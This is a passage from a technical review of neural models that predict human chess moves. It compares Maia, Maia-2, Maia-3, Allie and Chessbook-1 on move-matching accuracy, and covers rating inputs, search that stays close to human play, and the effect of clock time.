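| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million |
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million |

"Nearest Maia" means the original Maia whose band is closest to the players' ratings. The margins of error are about 0.1 points, so even the small gaps are probably real for this set of positions.

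Maia-2 may be better than its score suggests. It trained on rapid games with rapid ratings, but this test uses blitz games with blitz ratings. A given rating means a weaker player at rapid than at blitz, so Maia-2 probably predicts the moves of somewhat weaker players than those in the test.

The change to a single model is worth less than it first appears. On the 2020 test positions, Tang and colleagues reported an average of 53.3% for Maia-2 against 51.4% for the best original Maia, a gain of almost two points. But that comparison uses the 1500 Maia for everybody, including the players above 2000. The Maias were never meant to be used like that. Choosing the best of the three tested Maias for each group gives a fairer comparison:

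| Players | Best of three Maias | Maia-2, same source of games | Maia-2, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600–1999 | 52.6% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| 2000 and above | 53.2% | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| Average | 52.4% | 52.7% | 53.3% |

Against the fairer baseline, Maia-2's lead shrinks to 0.8 points, and to 0.3 when both use games from the same source. Tang and colleagues attributed 73% of the improvement to the architecture and 27% to the extra data, but against this baseline the architecture accounts for less than half. Maia-2 does achieve its lead with a quarter of the parameters and without taking earlier moves as input, which the original Maias' design includes.

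Maia-2 predicts only slightly more moves correctly than the original Maia models, but its probabilities are noticeably better. Its average perplexity was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the 1900 Maia, the best of the original models on this measure.

### History, size and architecture

The large gap in the shared test is between Maia-2, at 52.0%, and Maia-3, at 57.1%. Both models receive both players' ratings, so access to the ratings can't explain the gap, though the way they enter the network might.

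Monroe and colleagues removed parts of the small version of Maia-3 to measure how much each contributed. The model scored 54.0% without earlier positions and 55.4% with seven. Giving it 31 made no further difference. Replacing the geometric bias with simpler ways of encoding the squares lowered the score by about 0.7 points. Enlarging the network from 5 million to 79 million parameters raised the score by 1.7 points.

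The gap of 5.1 points therefore splits into 1.4 for history, 1.7 for size and 2.0 for all other differences between Maia-2 and a small Maia-3 with no history. The other differences include Maia-3's new architecture, its newer training games and its training on blitz, the speed used in the test. Nobody has measured their effects separately. The split is approximate, because history might be worth more or less in a larger network.

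Other studies found that move history helps more. In the original Maia, it added about three percentage points to move-matching accuracy. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that also takes the clock into account. With the board and the rating alone, the model matched 47.6% of moves on its own test set of 1.1 million positions. Adding the earlier moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding time information raised it to 55.2%. The paper concludes that such models are limited mainly by the assumption that only the current position matters, and less by network capacity or the amount of data.

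Maia-3 gives good reason to doubt that that conclusion holds in general. Its small version reached 54.0% without any move history, on different but similar positions. Earlier moves seem to help a network a lot when it processes the board poorly, perhaps because they provide information about the position that it would otherwise miss, and less when it processes the board well.

When Allie's developers halved the number of training games, its accuracy fell by 1.0 point. Halving the size of the network lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while doubling it added only 0.3. They concluded that the supply of human games was the main constraint. Maia-3 later surpassed Allie's accuracy with less than a quarter of the parameters, so there was still room to improve the design.

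These gains also differ by rating. Monroe and colleagues added games by very weak and very strong players to the test set, for a total of 1,087,778 positions. History helped most with weak players, and a larger network helped most with strong ones. For very strong players, Maia-3 beat the best earlier model without search by up to five points. At low and middle ratings, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so a larger network has little more to learn from them. Strong players are more consistent, but it takes a large network to capture the reasons for their moves.

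### Nobody has taken the rating away

One direct way to test the rating input is to train the same network twice, once with ratings and once without, and compare the scores. Another way, which takes less compute, is to give a finished model false ratings and see how much accuracy it loses. The papers on Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3 report neither test.

Tang and colleagues trained a version of Maia-2 without its "skill-aware attention", and average accuracy fell from 52.7% to 51.8%. This doesn't measure the effect of the rating input, because that version still received both players' ratings, joined directly to the features of the position. It also had no attention layers, so part of the drop may come from having a smaller network. Otter's simplest version also keeps the rating, so it doesn't measure the effect either.

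GPT-3.5's score comes closer to an accidental test of false ratings. The published prompt presents the game as a draw between Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800, followed by the moves. If Allie's developers used this header throughout, GPT-3.5 got the wrong ratings for nearly every game. It still matched 53.7% of moves, more than Maia-2 did with approximately correct ratings. No matching run used the true ratings, so the effect of the false ones is unknown, but a model can apparently predict fairly well without correct ratings if it sees the earlier moves.

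The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much knowing the rating improves accuracy. Using the 1500 Maia for everyone gives an average of 51.4%, and choosing the best of three Maias for each group gives 52.4%, so knowing roughly how strong the players are adds about one percentage point. The gain would be smaller if a single network trained on everyone without ratings did better than the 1500 Maia, which it might. Finer ratings might make the gain larger.

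Tang and colleagues also measured how often Maia-2 changes its predicted move when only one rating changes. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the prediction in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%. The separate Maia models for ratings 1100 and 1900 disagree in 35% of positions. The comparison is loose because the positions and training games differ, but some of that 35% probably came from training the networks separately rather than from differences in skill.

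In the positions where those two Maias disagree, the model from the player's rating band predicts the move correctly 11 to 14 percentage points more often. If the same held for Maia-2 on its 22% of positions, giving it a rating from the wrong end of the scale would lower its accuracy by 2.4 to 3.1 points. Leaving the rating out should lower accuracy less, since the model's predictions would then fall somewhere in between.

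Move-matching accuracy probably understates the effect of the rating, because the rating can change a model's probabilities without changing its first choice. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) shows this in Maia-3. Litman changed only the rating input, from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and kept the network's weights fixed. Many of his test positions contain a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, here the king and the queen. In 368 of 500 positions with a knight fork, the fork was Maia-3's first choice at all nineteen ratings, so accuracy would not show any effect of the rating there. Yet in positions where the model plays the fork, the probability of the next-best move fell from 13–15% at a rating of 700 to 6–9% at 2500. The probability of the most tempting blunder fell by more than half for knights, rooks and pawns,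 and by a third for bishops.

Litman also measured where in the network the work happens. Maia-3 passes a position through eight layers, each with several attention heads, the units that carry out attention. He switched off each head in turn and recorded how much the score of the fork changed. He then averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to the heads whose removal mattered more:

average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

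As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces. In all four cases it rose at each of the 18 steps. The average depth also increased for quiet moves and blunders. Blunders became less likely as the rating rose, so growing confidence in a good move doesn't fully explain the shift.

The shift is also very uneven. For rook forks, the average depth rose from 3.13 at a rating of 700 to 3.41 at 1100, and then only to 3.63 at 2500, so more than half of the change came in the first 400 points. The response is strongly curved even though the input changes linearly with rating, as Monroe and colleagues' design requires.

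The rating input therefore changes what Maia-3 computes as well as what it predicts. But Litman's experiment had no human answers to compare with, so it can't show whether 700-rated players really choose the second-best move about twice as often as 2500-rated players in these positions.

### Inferring skill from the moves

A model that takes earlier moves as input can also infer the player's strength from them. A player who has already left two pieces to be taken for free is probably not a master. The earlier moves could therefore partly replace the rating, in which case removing the rating would worsen Allie's predictions less than Maia-2's.

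Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a network infers players' skill from the moves alone. He trained two small language models only to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games, written as plain text ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). The models received no ratings or rules.

He then trained linear probes on the models' activations between turns 25 and 35 of a game to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The best probe on the larger model was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network of the same size with random weights. Training therefore added about 21 points. The random network scores above 50% because its activations still preserve some information about the moves.

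The 90.5% also depends on leaving out players rated between 1550 and 2050, who made up most of the players in the data. When Karvonen used a probe to predict the exact rating instead, it was off by 150 points on average, against 215 for the random network. The range of ratings was narrow enough that even a poor method would come close.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the model used what the probe found, Karvonen averaged the model's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted one average from the other. While the model played, he added the difference, a "skill vector", to its internal numbers or subtracted it from them. He also derived such a vector from the probe. Each version played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish.

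| Model and starting position | Win rate, unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger model, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drop when he subtracted the skill vector is weak evidence on its own, since almost any interference with a network makes it play worse, though Karvonen did check that at least 98% of the moves stayed legal. The rise after random opening moves is more convincing, because it's hard to make a network play better by damaging it. He thinks a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between very weak players, so the model predicts weak moves from then on, and adding the vector cancels that inference. If he is right, the model had been estimating skill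 from the moves and adjusting its own moves to match.

He measured wins but did not test whether the model with skill subtracted better predicts the moves of weak players. It may play badly in ways that real weak players don't.

Telling strong from weak is also much easier than placing a player in a narrow band. The seven n-gram models in *Predicting Human Chess Moves* identified the right skill group in at most 31.7% of games (guessing would get 14.3%), and their success varied a great deal by group:

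| Average rating of the players | From 16 plies | From 100 plies |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1000 | 37.2% | 22.3% |
| 1000–1400 | 35.4% | 39.0% |
| 1400–1600 | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| 1600–1800 | 24.5% | 27.9% |
| 1800–2000 | 26.6% | 31.8% |
| 2000–2250 | 32.0% | 27.6% |
| 2250 and above | 43.3% | 15.3% |

Using more moves improved accuracy for the four groups between 1000 and 2000, but for the strongest players accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. The researchers suggest that beginners play erratically after the opening and that experts play in ways too sophisticated for the model. The amount of training data may also matter. The seven training sets ranged from about 0.5 million to 3 million games, and a model trained on fewer games gives lower probabilities to unfamiliar sequences, whoever is playing. If the lowest- and highest-rated groups had the smallest sets, their models' probabilities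 would fall further below the other models' with every move after the opening.

The same researchers found that choosing a model by skill group improved the top prediction by up to 6.6% over a program that takes the most confident prediction from any of the seven models. That is a poor way to combine them, and a comparison with one model trained on all the games would have better tested what the grouping adds.

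A network that takes the board as input does better than these word-counting models. In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) trained one on 1.2 million Lichess games to estimate both players' ratings from a single game. Its average error was 239 points with the moves alone and 182 with the clock times as well, compared with 346 for always guessing the mean rating. In blitz games, the speed Allie and Maia-3 were trained on, the error from moves alone was 244 points. The network's estimates tend toward the middle of the rating range. For one bullet game between players rated 2922 and 3163, it estimated 1459 and 1460.

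The moves of one game give some information about a player's rating, but far too little to place it within a 100-point band. At the first move, a model has no earlier moves from which to infer the rating, so it needs the rating as an input if it has to imitate a 1500-rated player from the start. Later in the game, the rating and the earlier moves provide some of the same information.

Maia-3's results leave open how much the information in the rating overlaps with that in the game history. Monroe and colleagues think history helps with weak players because it gives information about who is playing. But going from seven earlier positions to 31 did not improve the predictions, although a longer record should be better evidence of skill. Perhaps the rating had already supplied that information, and the last few moves were useful mainly because they reveal the player's current plan. Training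 Maia-3 without ratings at each length of history would help to settle this. If the longer history then improved the predictions, it would be supplying information about skill that the model now gets from the rating.

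## Whether a model of players at one rating plays at that rating

A model can predict the moves of players at a given rating well and still win too many or too few games for that rating. CSSLab, the University of Toronto lab that developed Maia, put three of the original networks on Lichess as bots. The bots, maia1, maia5 and maia9, have target ratings of 1100, 1500 and 1900. Anyone can play them, and they gain and lose rating points as people do.

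Jacob and colleagues looked at the bots' ratings in 2021. The weakest models appeared to play better than the people they imitated. The strongest was clearly below 1950, the middle of its training band, at every speed except bullet. The ratings rose from one model to the next, but by much less than the ratings of the players they imitated.

These networks were the best predictors of human moves at the time. The ones that imitate weak players play better than those players, because mistakes cancel out when a model averages many players. The one that imitates strong players plays worse than they do, mainly because it doesn't calculate moves ahead.

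### How averaging removes mistakes

In a hypothetical position, 60% of players at some rating find the sound move, and the other 40% split evenly among eight different mistakes, 5% each. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly always picks the sound move under top-move play. Under sampling, it errs 40% of the time, as the players do.

Top-move play also matches the human's move 60% of the time, compared with 38% for sampling (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²). A developer who chose between the two by how often they match the human's move would therefore pick top-move play, which never makes a mistake in this position.

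The effect reverses when players share a mistake. If 60% of them fall for the same trap and 40% avoid it, top-move play makes that mistake every time. The mistake only has to be more popular than the sound move, even if most players avoid it. Conversely, if 20% of players find the sound move and the other 80% split evenly among eight mistakes, the sound move is the most popular, so top-move play plays it every time.

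Temperatures between 0 and 1 give results in between. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to 1. The table shows how often each method errs in the two positions, and how many mistakes it makes in a game with ten positions of the scattered type and two of the shared type.

| How the move is chosen | Scattered mistakes | One shared mistake | Mistakes per game |
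|---|---|---|---|
| By the players, or by sampling at temperature 1 | 40% | 60% | 5.2 |
| By sampling at temperature 0.5 | 5% | 69% | 1.9 |
| By top-move play | 0% | 100% | 2.0 |

Lowering the temperature makes this bot stronger overall, but it also changes which mistakes the bot makes. The odd slips nearly disappear, and the bot falls for standard traps more often. So a developer could tune the temperature until a bot had the right rating and still get a mixture of mistakes that no real player makes.

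Real games contain both types of position. The 2020 Maias predicted about a quarter of players' terrible blunders exactly. A bot that always plays the model's top move would therefore repeat those blunders and often avoid the rest, but it would also make some blunders that the real player avoided.

### Training only on games below a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues worked out when a model can outperform everyone it learned from, which they call transcendence. Each move in a position has a reward, such as the chance of winning after it. A model transcends its sources if its average reward is higher than that of the best player in the data.

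They first show that sampling at temperature 1 can't achieve this when all the players are equally likely to be the one moving. The model's policy is then the plain average of the players' policies, and its reward *R* is the average of theirs. For *k* players,

*R*(model) = (1/*k*) × Σᵢ *R*(player *i*) ≤ the highest *R*(player *i*)

An average can't be higher than the largest value in it. The proof covers only single decisions, with a reward for each move. Over a whole game, the blend could do worse than the average player, because one player's attacking move may fit badly with another's defensive plan.

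The limit also depends on weighting the players equally. If players who are good at rook endings steer their games towards such endings, they have more weight in the blend in those positions. Zhang and colleagues say that sampling might then outperform every player, but they leave this case for later work.

Low temperatures remove the limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can transcend at some low temperature exactly when top-move play would beat the best player. This can happen with a single player who usually finds the best move but sometimes moves at random. The random moves are spread over many options, so top-move play leaves them out. The mistakes it removes can therefore come from one player's inconsistency as well as from differences between players.

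A model can also play better than the players it imitates when they are good at different things. Suppose three players each know a different third of all positions perfectly and pick at random among 20 legal moves in the rest. In any position, one of them plays the best move and the other two each find it 5% of the time, so the average probability of the best move is (1 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 37%. Every other move gets about 3%. A model that always plays the most likely move under this average would therefore play perfectly, although each player knew only a third of the positions.

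To test this in chess, the researchers trained three networks of 50 million parameters each on Lichess games from January to October 2023. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The input was the moves as plain text, without a board or any ratings. Each network played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. The researchers had estimated the Lichess ratings of these levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 from several hundred games against the Maia bots.

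At a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays its top move, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Neither beat its cap at high temperatures. The first network's gain of around 450 points is far too large to be noise, since the margin of error over 300 games is much smaller. But these ratings come from games against handicapped Stockfish, which makes different mistakes from a person, so the networks might score differently against human opponents.

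Fewer illegal moves could explain part of the gain. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, and low temperatures probably make such failures rarer. But Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish to judge the moves themselves, in 100 games by the network capped at 1000:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Moves that were Stockfish's first choice |
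|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain is only about two percentage points a move. The temperature hardly matters in most positions, but in a few it adds more than five points. This unevenness is to be expected if the network gains mainly by avoiding blunders at critical moments.

The network capped at 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its training data was not diverse enough. A 1000-rated player behaves somewhat like a 1500-rated player with added noise, and averaging removes the noise. A 1500-rated player is less like a noisy 2000-rated player, because 1500-rated players have more of their mistakes in common.

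They checked this by measuring how much players' moves varied in positions that had occurred more than a hundred times. The moves varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500, as they should if the explanation is right. The check covers only openings, some early middlegames and endings.

A simpler possible explanation is that the third network stopped at 1500 because of its own limits, not because of the data. All three networks have the same design, and about 1500 may be the highest rating a network of this size can reach from text alone. Training the same design on games by much stronger players would help to separate the two explanations. Also, 1500 was the maximum rating in the data, not the average, so a network that plays at 1450 after learning from everyone below 1500 still plays better than most of those players.

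*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later named this removal of errors "skill denoising". It lists two other ways a model can outperform its sources, "skill selection" and "skill generalization", and studies all three with simulated experts instead of chess players.

### Why models of strong players play too weakly

Averaging should help a model of strong players as well, so something else must make it play below their level. The best evidence comes from the Allie paper. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* tested several bots in blitz games against people on Lichess. One version of Allie sampled its moves at temperature 1 and received the opponent's rating as its own. Another bot used whichever original Maia was closest in rating. Both played about as well as opponents rated below 2100. Against players above 2400, Allie scored 11.1% and Maia 12.5%, while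 a bot of equal strength would score 50%.

Sampling explains part of this. Suppose strong players blunder on 1% of their moves and a model assigns blunders a 3% probability. The model's top choice is unaffected, so its accuracy doesn't change, and its negative log-likelihood rises by only about 0.009, compared with a typical value above 1. But over 40 moves, a bot that samples from the model makes 1.2 blunders on average instead of 0.4. Strong opponents punish most blunders, so an error that barely affects the prediction scores can decide the game.

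One of Allie's opponents, rated 2038, complained that when the bot gave away a piece, the mistake "seemed to come out of nowhere". Other players also mentioned late blunders. The players knew they were facing a bot, which may have affected their impressions.

One version of Allie always played its top move, with its rating input fixed at 2500. Another sampled its moves, and against 2500-rated opponents it got nearly the same rating input, so the two differed mainly in how they chose a move. The sampling version performed like a 2136-rated player and the top-move version like a 2260-rated one. Removing the random slips that come from sampling therefore raised the bot's performance by about 120 points but left it about 240 points below 2500.

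The rest of the gap probably comes from calculation. A strong player may reject a natural-looking capture after seeing that it loses a piece three moves later. The network has to evaluate the capture in a single pass, and if the evaluation is wrong, the bad capture is its top choice.

Not every network that plays without search has this limit. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* mentions earlier work in which a network reached grandmaster level without search by learning from an engine's evaluations. Those evaluations result from a great deal of calculation. A record of human moves shows only what the player decided, so a network has to infer the reasons from many examples.

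### Search that keeps to human moves

An ordinary engine search would make these bots strong enough, but they would soon play like engines. Jacob and colleagues wanted a search that improves a human policy without moving far from it. They used a 2020 result by Grill and colleagues, which showed that AlphaZero's tree search already approximately solves a problem of this form.

As *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* writes it, the search looks for the policy π that maximises

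Σ π(*a*) × *Q*(*a*) − λ × *D*(π ‖ *p*)

The sum runs over the legal moves *a*. *Q*(*a*) is the result the search expects from a move, and *p* is the policy learned from human games. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π departs from *p*:

*D*(π ‖ *p*) = Σ π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*)/*p*(*a*))

It is zero when the two policies are identical. It becomes very large if π often plays a move that people almost never choose. The number λ sets the price of departing from the human policy, and adding such a penalty is called regularisation, hence "KL-regularised search". (Jacob and colleagues put the two policies in the opposite order inside *D*, which changes the exact solution but not the trade-off.)

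For the formula above, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to *p*(*a*) × *e*^(*Q*(*a*)/λ). In an invented example, results run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Human policy | Value from search | Result with λ = 1 | Result with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural developing move | 60% | 0.0 | 59% | 42% |
| Strong quiet move | 30% | 0.2 | 36% | 58% |
| Capture that loses a piece | 10% | −0.8 | 4% | 0.1% |

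With λ at 1, the move probabilities stay close to the human ones, but the blunder's probability falls by more than half. With λ at 0.2, the blunder almost disappears and the strong move becomes the most likely choice. A strange computer move that people choose once in 10,000 games remains very unlikely at this setting. Even if the search gave it a value of 0.3, higher than any move in the table, its probability would rise only to about 0.03%.

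Jacob and colleagues controlled λ through the setting *c* in the search, where a larger *c* keeps the search closer to the human policy. To measure strength, they played 1,000 games at each setting between a network with search and the same network without it, sampling moves from both at temperature 1. They used Maia for chess and a network trained on professional games for Go. Most settings improved both strength and prediction, and some versions with search won over 90% of their games while predicting human moves better than the network alone.

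These versions didn't play against people, so the result doesn't show which setting would make the 1900 Maia play at 1900. It does show that the network can become much stronger without its choices becoming less human, at least as measured by accuracy.

This seems to contradict the 2020 experiments, in which search made Maia's predictions worse. The objective may explain the difference. Search shifts the policy towards moves that win more often. A small shift can bring the policy closer to what people play, because people also try to win and look ahead a little. But a large shift makes it favour those moves more than people do, and the 2020 search probably had this effect because it gave the human policy too little weight.

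The right step is larger for stronger players. Jacob and colleagues also found that search helped each Maia most when it was predicting players rated above its training band. Adding careful search to a model of 1500-rated players thus changes its predictions in roughly the direction that players change as they improve.

### Allie's adaptive search

Allie's developers added the idea that people don't calculate equally long on every move. Allie also predicts how many seconds a person would think, and the program uses this prediction to set the number of rollouts:

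*N* = *k* × *t*, rounded down

where *t* is the predicted thinking time and *k* is a constant, which the developers chose so that the average came to 50 rollouts. If *k* were 10, an obvious recapture with a predicted time of one second would get 10 rollouts, and a difficult decision with a predicted time of 20 seconds would get 200.

A longer search would normally weaken the penalty for leaving the human policy, because λ is proportional to *c*/√*N*. The developers keep λ constant by increasing *c* in proportion to √*N*, so on a difficult move Allie gets better estimates of each move's value under the same penalty. The estimates come from a part of the network that learned to predict who won human games, so no engine is involved.

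2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against five bots. The developers sorted the opponents into groups 200 rating points wide, from 1000 to 2600. For each group they calculated the bot's performance rating, the rating that would explain its score against those opponents. The gap is the difference between this rating and the opponents' average rating. For a bot that adapts to its opponent, the gap should be zero.

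| Bot | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top move, set to 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 rollouts on every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

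Against 2500-rated players, adaptive search raised Allie's performance by almost 400 points over sampling alone. It raised accuracy over the whole test set of human positions only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the improvement came at ratings of 2300 and above. Comparing the two versions by accuracy alone would therefore miss most of the difference in their playing strength.

The fixed search averaged the same number of rollouts and had the same accuracy, 55.9%, but performed 210 points worse against the strongest group. The developers conclude that a bot reaches expert strength by searching more in the positions where people think longest.

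At the low end of the ratings, search made the match slightly worse. Sampling alone put Allie 34 points above its 1100-rated opponents, and adaptive search put it about 96 points above them, probably the largest gap in its row. Weak players do little accurate calculation, so a bot meant to play like them may need less search, or none.

The averages are less precise than they look. If the games were spread evenly over five bots and eight groups, each combination would have about 190 games, and the standard error of a performance rating would be about 25 points. Even a bot with no true gap would then show an average gap of around 20. The improvement from 127 to 49 is too large for sampling error to explain, but the difference between 80 and 49 is less certain, especially as there were probably fewer games at the extremes.

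A performance rating also depends on the opponents. The top-move version of Allie had the same settings in all its games, yet it performed at 1799 against the weakest group and 2260 against the strongest. It won nearly every game against the weakest group, which puts only a loose lower limit on its strength. A similar effect may explain why the nearest Maia, which is the 1900 model for a 2500-rated opponent, performed at 2138, although Jacob and colleagues had judged the same model weaker than 1950. Strong players may also take a casual game against a bot less seriously than a game against a rival.

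Allie's later public record is consistent with it being a little too strong for its usual opponents. Digital Trends' *Blindsided by brutal AI chess bots?* reports more than 11,500 games on Lichess, with over 6,500 wins, just over 4,000 losses and more than 500 draws. That is a score of about 61%, which corresponds to playing roughly 80 rating points above its opponents. The totals don't separate opponents by rating, so they can't show at which ratings Allie scores higher than it should.

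### Three models with nearly equal predictions

By October 2026 the leading models predicted blitz moves about equally well, so their differences in strength are easier to see. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, compared Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, a much larger successor to Allie, with his own model, Chessbook-1. He built Chessbook-1 for the training games on the chess site Chessbook, so he has an interest in the outcome, and he also chose the tests.

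He took 28,000 positions from Lichess blitz games played in September 2026, after the training data of all three models ended. He drew equally from seven rating bands and left out time scrambles. These conditions suited Maia-3, which was trained only on blitz. The results for four of the bands are below, along with the overall results.

| | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 199 million | 79 million | 5.6 billion |
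| Accuracy, players rated 600–1000 | 46.9% | 48.1% | 48.5% |
| Accuracy, 1400–1800 | 54.9% | 55.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, 2200–2400 | 61.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| Accuracy, 2600 and above | 63.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy, all seven bands | 57.3% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Typical probability given to the human's move | 27.3% | 27.6% | 27.9% |
| Marcus's grade for matching strength | 81/100 | 56/100 | 48/100 |

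Marcus calls the overall prediction result a statistical tie. The second-last row is a geometric mean, and its values of 27.3% and 27.9% are equivalent to negative log-likelihoods of 1.30 and 1.28. So the models are close in the probabilities they give as well as in their top choices. For comparison, Maia-2 matched 50% of the moves, and a Stockfish limited to the player's rating matched between 24% and 40%.

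The strength grades are much further apart. Marcus says that Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings and that Allie 2.0 is further from its target at very low and very high ratings. He grades on his own scale, so the difference of 25 between Chessbook-1 and Maia-3 can't be read as rating points. He also developed the winning model, so the grades need an independent test, preferably with rated games against people, as in the first Allie study.

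Still, the direction of Marcus's results agrees with the earlier work. Allie 2.0, by far the largest model, predicts slightly better than the others but has the lowest grade for strength. Chessbook-1 was the least accurate of the three on players rated 600 to 1000, but Marcus describes it as the only one that plays at the right strength at every rating.

His complaint about Maia-3 at low ratings resembles what Jacob and colleagues saw in the weakest of the original Maias. Averaging may be part of the cause if the bot favours its most probable moves. The training data could also contribute. Monroe and colleagues left out every position after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds, so Maia-3 was not trained on the mistakes people make in the last seconds of a blitz game, and those mistakes lower a real player's rating.

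## How the clock changes the play of the same person

A player with a blitz rating of 1500 plays much worse with five seconds left than with five minutes, though the rating is the same. Separate ratings for bullet, blitz and rapid account for some of the effect of speed, but not for how a player's moves change within a game as time runs out.

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan measured how often players blunder with different amounts of time left. They used online games with three minutes per player and kept only positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all such positions, so the researchers could tell for certain whether a move gave up a win or a draw. The blunder rate was nearly flat while players had more than about ten seconds left and rose steeply below that. Extra time reduced errors proportionally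 more for stronger players.

The position still mattered more than the clock. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left blundered less often in fairly safe positions than players rated 1800 with about 50 seconds left did in dangerous ones.

### What the 30-second filter removes

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg filtered out play with under 30 seconds on the clock when they trained the original Maias, and Monroe and colleagues did the same for Maia-3. These models therefore imitate people who have time to think, and a bot built on one of them chooses its moves the same way with five seconds left as with several minutes.

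The filter can remove much of the data. Applying it and dropping the first ten plies of each game removes 29% of a set of 721,907 blitz positions from May 2026. In a one-minute bullet game, half of each player's starting time is below the 30-second mark.

Allie's training data includes hurried moves, and only its accuracy tests leave them out. But Allie receives the time control without the remaining time, so it learns a blend of calm and hurried play. A model trained only on calm moves is too strong when short of time, and a model trained on the blend has the same problem but is also too weak when there is plenty of time.

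### Four extra tokens

Dziwniel and Lu used the design of Maia-3, which has 64 tokens for the board, and added four tokens for time. One gives the time control, meaning the starting time and any seconds added after each move. Two give the players' remaining times. The fourth summarises how long the players spent on each of the last eight plies.

Like the ratings, each clock token is a mixture of two learned vectors, but the mixture follows a logarithmic scale, so going from ten seconds to five is as large a step as going from five minutes to two and a half. This suits chess because losing five seconds hardly matters at the start of a game but can decide it at the end. Every square can attend to the time tokens, so the clock can affect the probability of any move.

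Other models represent the clock differently. Siu and Istead write the remaining times, and the time each player took on the last turn, into UniMaia's text prompt. *Otter* uses the fraction of the starting time that remains.

Dziwniel and Lu trained two networks of about 23 million parameters for the same number of steps. One received the time information, and the other received zeros in its place. The training data was 1.8 billion positions from Lichess games of 2023 to 2025, balanced across ratings from 1200 to 2500 and across bullet, blitz and rapid. The test set was 1,485,359 moves from May 2026.

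### Accuracy with and without the clock

| Share of starting time left | With clock | Without clock | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 54.76% | 54.18% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 59.41% | 58.60% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 59.60% | 58.45% | 1.15 |
| Below 5% | 59.05% | 56.61% | 2.45 |
| All positions | 56.19% | 55.46% | 0.73 |

The last 5% of the time is the last nine seconds of a three-minute game, or the last three seconds of a one-minute game. Only about 3% of the test positions come from this period, so the large gain there adds less than a tenth of a point to the overall figure.

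More than half of the overall gain comes from positions with plenty of time left, which make up roughly 70% of the test set. Time pressure can't be the main reason for the gain in those positions. Part of it may come from the time control alone, because a 1500 rating means something different in bullet than in rapid, and the network without time information has no input showing which type of game it is predicting.

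The gain also grows with rating, from 0.61 points for players rated 1200–1500 to 0.91 for players rated 2100–2500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that strong players respond to the clock more systematically. They repeated the comparison with three shorter training runs of each network, and every network with the clock beat every one without it.

The third column is evidence that hurried moves aren't random. Even without the clock as an input, the network predicted moves made with less than 5% of the time left more accurately than moves made with over half left. This doesn't show that hurry makes people predictable, because time scrambles mostly happen late in the game, when moves are generally easier to predict. But the discarded moves still contain plenty for a model to learn.

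Time information helped *Otter* by more than two points, even though that model covers only rapid games, where time scrambles should be rarer. The reason is unclear, but as with move history, a network that extracts less from the board position may gain more from any extra information.

### How much the missing scrambles cost Maia-3

Dziwniel and Lu also trained a version with 79 million parameters and compared it with the released Maia-3 of the same size.

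| Test positions | Maia-3 | Clock-aware model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, with Maia-3's own filters | 57.46% | 57.88% | 0.42 |
| All blitz | 57.04% | 57.60% | 0.56 |
| Bullet, blitz and rapid | 55.45% | 56.79% | 1.34 |

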